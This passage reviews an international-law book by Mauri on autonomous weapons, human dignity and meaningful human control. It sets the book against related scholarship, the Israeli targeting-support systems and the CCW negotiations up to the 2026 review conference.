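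In the article, Mauri writes that one could argue that humanity and public conscience "already proscribe" autonomous killing, but he admits that general recognition of this "still does not seem in sight". He is more cautious in the thesis, where he says the moral argument will gain legal force only if and when enough states and other actors accept it. By that test, the prohibition was not yet law when he wrote.

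A sceptic might also ask why the Holy See wants a treaty if these weapons are already unlawful. Mauri answers convincingly that a written ban would make the law more certain and be more likely to change what states do. States often put existing obligations into treaties for these reasons.

The Holy See's reasons are religious. It teaches that a soldier must treat the enemy as another self, because God made both in his image. Mauri thinks people can reach the same conclusion without sharing this belief, for example through Kant or through *ubuntu*, an African tradition which holds that nobody can exist as a human being in isolation.

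Pope Leo XIV restated the position in May 2026 in *Magnifica Humanitas*, his first encyclical (an authoritative letter on church teaching). Human Rights Watch's *Vatican Urges Strict Regulation of Artificial Intelligence in War* (2026) reports that he insisted lethal decisions "cannot be delegated to opaque or automated processes". PBS's *Pope calls for robust regulation of AI in manifesto* reports that he also called it "not permissible" to entrust irreversible, lethal decisions to AI. His wording covers the lawful killing of the soldier on the road as well as mistakes, so it agrees with the position Mauri analysed.

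Human Rights Watch also counts 130 states that support a treaty to prohibit or regulate autonomous weapons. Mauri could cite them as evidence of a growing public conscience, but many may want a treaty because they think present law permits the weapons, and some may want only regulation.

### A common core

Mauri next tries to connect dignity with humanity. Lawyers once treated the law of war and the law of peace as separate systems. Most now think they complement each other, and some want to harmonise them as far as possible. Mauri argues that the two bodies of law share an origin whichever theory is right. The Yugoslavia tribunal held in 2001 that both "take as their starting point the concern for human dignity", and Meron called the principle of humanity their "common denominator".

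Mauri infers that dignity in human rights law and humanity in IHL express the same requirement, that no machine should decide to take a human life. The requirement would therefore still apply to the armed robot on a border after war broke out and soldiers began to cross.

The inference goes further than the case law. The core the courts have identified consists of minimum protections, such as the ban on torture and the humane treatment of prisoners. The two bodies of law still differ on whether a state may kill someone who threatens nobody. Combining two principles of uncertain force does not make either more certain. Mauri partly allows for this by adding that the international community would still have to acknowledge the demand.

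### Meaningful human control

In Geneva, the demand is usually for meaningful human control. The British campaign group Article 36 introduced the phrase in 2013, and almost everyone now supports some version of it. Mauri distinguishes a narrow reading from a broad one.

On the narrow reading, a human must deliberate about each attack in its actual circumstances. Pressing a button because a computer recommends it is not enough. Noel Sharkey, a computer scientist, requires an operator who understands the situation, can notice unexpected changes, has time to consider the significance of the target and can call off the attack. The Holy See's 2016 working paper is similarly strict and also requires surroundings that are "perfectly circumscribed and known".

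The broad reading is closer to American policy, which requires "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force" and does not refer to individual attacks. Under this reading, humans can exercise control by designing a reliable system and deciding where to send it. A commander would meet the requirement by sending a well-tested weapon to patrol the soldier's road. Under the narrow reading, someone would also have to consider the attack on the soldier before the weapon fired.

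Most supporters want human control so that somebody will be responsible when things go wrong. Mauri thinks the law can secure responsibility by other means, so this purpose does not justify the narrow reading. He thinks the better reason for human control is to preserve human deliberation about killing, even when the killing is lawful.

Critics reply that this could lead to more deaths. Peter Margulies points out that humans are "prone to a legion of errors", and Rebecca Crootof would reject any definition of control that increased the danger to soldiers and civilians. Kenneth Anderson, Daniel Reisner and Matthew Waxman argue that the principle of humanity favours whatever protects people best, whether a human or a machine operates it.

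In the conclusion to the thesis, Mauri answers that this argument confuses two meanings of "humanity". A machine may act humanely, in the sense of causing little suffering, without being human. It can apply the categories in a legal rule, but it cannot understand the values behind the rule or what it means to end a life. Mauri calls the resulting inequality between attacker and target an "asymmetry in humanity".

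This explains why a human decision might matter, but not how much. If a machine would kill fewer civilians than soldiers would, then under the narrow reading some people would die so that a human could make the decision. Mauri does not explain how to weigh those deaths against the value of deliberation. He presents his answer as "more an hypothesis for further research than an actual answer".

Mauri is equally careful about whether the narrow reading is already law. No treaty on the use of force mentions meaningful human control. The African Commission on Human and Peoples' Rights called for it in a 2015 comment on the right to life, and the European Parliament did the same in a 2018 resolution, but neither text is binding or defines the phrase.

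Mauri does not find a customary rule either. States use the same words but mean different things by them. Russia, for example, said at the Geneva meetings that it did not doubt the need for human control, but repeatedly expressed scepticism about any new legal document on these weapons.

Mauri thinks human control would fit best among the general principles of international law. Some lawyers describe these as the axioms of the legal order, such as good faith and the equality of states, and a few would add human life and dignity. These principles need less state practice than custom does, but the international community must still recognise them. It cannot recognise human control as a single principle while some states want a human to consider every attack and others are satisfied with good design.

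Mauri classifies meaningful human control as, for now, a "programmatic" principle, which guides new lawmaking but binds no one. He compares it with sustainable development in environmental law. Meaningful human control could become binding if states agreed on its purpose, but he thinks they would first have to clarify why autonomous killing is immoral, which they had not yet done in the Geneva debate.

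## How was the book received, and where does it stand in the legal literature?

Dignity and humanity would gain the legal force Mauri hopes for only if other lawyers and, above all, states took up his argument. Lawyers have said little about the book in print. The publicity for Mauri (2022) carries one endorsement, from Edoardo Greppi of the University of Turin, who writes that the book adds a new perspective to the literature, that of protecting human beings against the use of force. He praises it for presenting human dignity as "a compass that must guide all the actors involved" in writing rules for autonomous weapons.

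Publishers print endorsements to help sell a book, and Greppi's, at two sentences, is too short to test the book's arguments. No independent review in English or Italian has come to light, though one may exist. Mauri's curriculum vitae lists no prize for the book, but it records that the 2020 article on the Holy See shared the Italian Society of International and European Union Law's 2021 award for best original article.

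Greppi's compass metaphor fits the thesis quite well, because Mauri treats human control as a guide for new law but not yet as binding on states.

Other scholars cite the book. Daniele Amoroso, who teaches at the University of Cagliari, lists it in *The legality of autonomous weapons systems under international humanitarian law* (2025) as one of ten international law monographs on the subject since 2020. He cites it once more on proposals to ban autonomous weapons that target people, but does not discuss its argument. He describes such a ban as a new rule that states could base on shared ethical concerns, not one they must already obey.

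Amoroso argues for human control on different grounds. He says the rule on precautions requires a human operator if having one makes targeting more accurate. People make mistakes when they are tired or under stress, while machines misread situations, and an enemy can fool them with manipulated images that would not mislead a person, so each can catch some of the other's errors.

This argument has an advantage over Mauri's because it relies on a detailed rule that already exists. But it also depends on the machine's weaknesses. If human operators stopped improving accuracy, the rule on precautions would no longer require them, and it would give no grounds for objecting to the lawful killing of the soldier on the road.

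### Other books on the same weapons

Many legal books on autonomous weapons concentrate on IHL. According to Courtney Westphal's review, Tim McFarland's 2020 monograph, *Autonomous Weapon Systems and the Law of Armed Conflict*, concludes that IHL "presents no impenetrable barriers" to developing and using such weapons. In his thesis, Mauri largely agrees about the detailed rules but looks for a barrier in the principle of humanity. His book is unusual in centring on the protection of the person and giving human rights law its own chapter.

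Dan Saxon's *Fighting Machines* is the closest book to Mauri's in subject. It also deals with dignity and human rights law, but Saxon is mainly concerned with the people who operate the weapons. Anna-Katharina Ferl explains in her review of *Fighting Machines* (2022) that Saxon follows Kant in understanding dignity as moral agency, the ability to make moral judgements. Soldiers and commanders lose some of that agency when they leave the decision to kill to a machine.

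Saxon can therefore say that the attack harmed the people who gave up the decision, without having to show that a machine wrongs its target in a way a sniper does not. But he must then weigh their moral agency against the lives that a more accurate machine might save. He accepts that "we must choose between different dignities", that is, between human life in the short term and moral agency in the long term.

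Ferl is unpersuaded because she thinks the two kinds of dignity depend on each other. She argues that when an army relies on biased data to choose targets, it wrongs the people it attacks and reduces its own operators to following a calculation. She adds that soldiers have not always shown the moral judgement Saxon credits them with. Saxon proposes designing weapons so that humans and machines work as a team, slowly enough for people to make the important decisions. He also draws on the "polluter pays" principle, which Mauri later adapted in *'Killer Pays'*.

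Accountability is the longest chapter of Afonso Seixas-Nunes's *The Legality and Accountability of Autonomous Weapon Systems*, published in the same month as Mauri's book. Seixas-Nunes separates three causes of an unlawful attack:

- An "accident" is the result of human fault in design, programming or maintenance.
- A "malfunction" is a technical failure of the kind any weapon can have.
- An "error" happens when the system misinterprets its data, for example, and departs from the mission people gave it.

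Seixas-Nunes would hold individuals responsible only for accidents. For programmers and technicians, he wants to revive *dolus eventualis*, a form of criminal intent in which someone foresees a harmful result and accepts the risk. This could extend international criminal law to some reckless conduct that it now tends not to cover.

Seixas-Nunes thinks existing law already makes the state that deployed the weapon responsible for its errors. Mauri disagrees about errors that reasonable precautions could not have prevented, the "false positives" for which he proposed a new treaty in *'Killer Pays'*. His reading fits past decisions on bombing errors better, but it leaves victims without a legal claim until such a treaty exists.

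Damian Copeland, a colonel in the Australian Defence Force, focuses on the duty to review new weapons under Article 36 of the First Additional Protocol. In his thesis, *The Article 36 legal review of weapons enhanced by AI*, he concludes that the traditional review is insufficient for autonomous weapons. Reviewers normally ask whether a weapon can be used lawfully and leave the rules on targeting to the commander who uses it. An autonomous weapon does part of the targeting itself, so Copeland wants reviewers to examine how well it does this. His book, *A Functional Approach to the Legal Review of Autonomous Weapon Systems* (2025), develops this proposal.

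Copeland sets out the functional review procedure in the Lieber Institute's *AWS Legal Review Series* (2024). Reviewers identify which targeting rules apply to each function of the software and what standard it must meet. They then test it in realistic scenarios with different terrain, weather and tactical conditions, which may show that a function is lawful in one setting but not another. Monitoring continues after the weapon enters service, which helps with systems that keep learning because reviewers need not wait for a deliberate modification. In March 2024, Copeland wrote that Australia would try out the functional review over the next one to two years.

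Copeland's method is much more practical than anything in Mauri's thesis, but it is narrower in scope. A weapon that correctly identified the lone soldier would pass the targeting test. Reviewers would require a human decision only if the state's own policy, which Copeland allows them to consider, required one.

In *Autonomous Weapons Systems and International Norms*, Ingvild Bode and Hendrik Huelss (2022) doubt that law alone can explain what is happening with autonomous weapons. They work in international relations and define norms as standards of appropriateness, which armed forces can change through what they do, without a treaty or new customary law. Their example is the armed drone, which no rule prohibits as a category. Access to drones seems to have made targeted killing acceptable to some states that might once have considered it improper.

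Bode and Huelss also compare earlier weapons. States regulated submarines and banned chemical weapons only after using them in war, but they banned blinding lasers before the technology was fully operational. States can therefore ban a weapon early, although they often use it first.

Bode and Huelss raise a problem for Mauri, who relies on the principle of humanity developing through history, because they give a reason to think it could also develop in the wrong direction. If armies get used to weapons that choose their own targets, states may come to see a human decision as unnecessary well before they agree that the law requires one.

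### Software that advises a human

Mauri has since written about decision-support systems, which leave the final decision to people, at least formally. *Numeri, persone, umanità* ("Numbers, people, humanity", 2024) examines three that the Israeli army has used against Hamas, called Gospel, Lavender and Where's Daddy. According to the IEMed (2025), a research institute on the Mediterranean, Gospel helps profile fixed targets such as buildings, while Lavender helps profile people. The profiles are then analysed, which may lead to a strike, usually from the air.

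None of these systems is an autonomous weapon in the sense used in the debate, because a human approves the attack. Mauri still questions whether the operators have meaningful human control. He relies on a press investigation alleging that the systems were wrong in around 10% of cases and that operators had about 20 seconds to select a target. Twenty seconds is enough time to confirm a computer's recommendation but hardly enough to investigate it.

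The article extends the thesis to Lavender, which is less autonomous than the systems Mauri had thought marked the start of something new, but raises many of the same worries. The process also resembles the algorithmic target construction he described in 2019, with a person added at the end.

Mauri argues that the Israeli decision-support systems are in practice inconsistent with the rules on distinction, proportionality and precautions, and with the principle of humanity in the Martens Clause, though he does not think the law prohibits decision-support systems as such. He also thinks such systems affect how armies interpret and apply those rules, a concern similar to Bode and Huelss's. As a remedy, he proposes that international and domestic judges rediscover what the principles require, above all the principle of humanity.

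The case against the Israeli systems depends on disputed facts. The army says its operations complied with the rules on proportionality. As Veronica Grazzi reports in *The role of the Lavender system* (2024), it also denies that Lavender is a "system" and calls it a simple database for cross-referencing intelligence. If analysts did check each name against other sources, the 20 seconds would matter much less. In *Sistemi di supporto alle decisioni basati sull'IA e crimini di guerra* (2024), Amoroso uses the same investigation to consider individual guilt, including the obstacles that reliance on such software creates for prosecutors and the new ways of committing crimes that it makes possible.

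### Regulation or a ban?

When the book appeared, states had not agreed to negotiate regulation or a ban. In 2016, they had assigned the subject to a Group of Governmental Experts under the CCW. At a review conference in December 2021, the ICRC and several campaign groups pressed for treaty negotiations, but states agreed only to continue talking, as Al Arabiya reported in *UN talks adjourn without deal to regulate 'killer robots'* (2021).

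The position the ICRC adopted in 2021, which Amoroso summarises, combines a ban with regulation. States would prohibit autonomous weapons that are designed to target people or whose operation is inherently unpredictable. Other autonomous weapons could attack only objects that are military by nature, such as tanks. They would operate for a limited time and in a limited area, away from civilians, under a human supervisor able to stop them.

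Mauri's argument about humanity leads to a similar distinction, because it depends on the target being human. There is no evidence that the ICRC took the idea from him or that the book influenced the talks.

The ICRC's October 2025 position paper, *Autonomous Weapon Systems and International Humanitarian Law*, treats "context-specific human assessments" as a requirement of existing IHL. This goes further than Mauri's reading of the detailed rules in the thesis, although requiring a human assessment does not necessarily mean requiring a human to decide on every attack. A later version of the ICRC's paper (2026) notes that armed forces already use autonomous weapons against missiles, radars and warships, generally where there are no civilians, and warns that they are loosening the limits on locations and targets.

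In August 2026, the ICRC published a working paper on what a binding treaty should contain. In it, the ICRC (2026) also addressed human rights, saying that using anti-personnel autonomous weapons in law enforcement would "likely be incompatible" with the rule that force must be absolutely necessary and a last resort. In the thesis, Mauri was more willing to imagine a machine that could wait long enough to comply. Also in August 2026, the ICRC's president and the UN Secretary-General jointly appealed for action. Al-Monitor (2026) reported that the ICRC's Laurent Gisel stressed that the organization was not asking for a ban on all autonomous weapons.

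In late 2024, 161 states supported a General Assembly resolution urging the experts to finish their work early, according to the campaign coalition Stop Killer Robots. The experts' Dutch chair circulated a draft known as the "rolling text". Amoroso notes that the May 2025 version called for "contextually appropriate human judgment and control" but contained no explicit ban on weapons that target people. It also did not specify whether a human had to approve each attack or could exercise control by planning the mission. Mauri had found this same disagreement behind the phrase "meaningful human control".

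Italy's position shows that regulation can be hard to distinguish from a ban. In a 2024 submission to the UN, Italy did not ask for a ban on anti-personnel systems, but it said an autonomous weapon is lawful only if a human still decides whether to use force against the selected target. Amoroso points out that a weapon meeting this condition would be only semi-autonomous. A rule presented as regulation would therefore exclude fully autonomous weapons.

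The experts' chair told a UN preparatory meeting that they had adopted their final report by consensus on 4 September 2026. The CCW's Seventh Review Conference ended on 21 November without a mandate to negotiate a binding treaty. According to the legal news service JURIST, states gave the experts two more years, 2027 and 2028, to draft an instrument. States will decide afterwards whether it should be a binding protocol or a non-binding framework.

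Austria, Belgium, Brazil, Ireland, Mexico, New Zealand and Panama led the states that wanted a binding protocol. Stop Killer Robots counted 98 states that supported or were open to negotiating a binding instrument. The United States preferred voluntary norms. Russia raised procedural objections and argued that existing IHL already governs the technology. Because the CCW works by consensus, their opposition was enough to block a mandate for treaty negotiations. The Swiss president of the conference called the compromise a "significant step forward", while JURIST quotes the ICRC as regretting the lack of a "clear and immediate negotiation mandate".

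Supporters could negotiate a treaty elsewhere, but it might not bind the states that matter most. In 2025, Amoroso counted 127 states in favour of a binding instrument, 12 explicitly opposed and others with no clear position. He listed the United States, Russia, the United Kingdom, Israel, India and Australia among those not in favour. He feared that such a treaty would end up like the one banning nuclear weapons, which no nuclear power has ratified.

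As a second-best option, Amoroso suggests that states write similar rules on autonomous weapons into their military manuals, which could gradually help form customary international law. Italy and the United Kingdom were updating their manuals when he wrote. Only the American manual had specific provisions at that time, so the practice would begin with a state that opposes a binding treaty.
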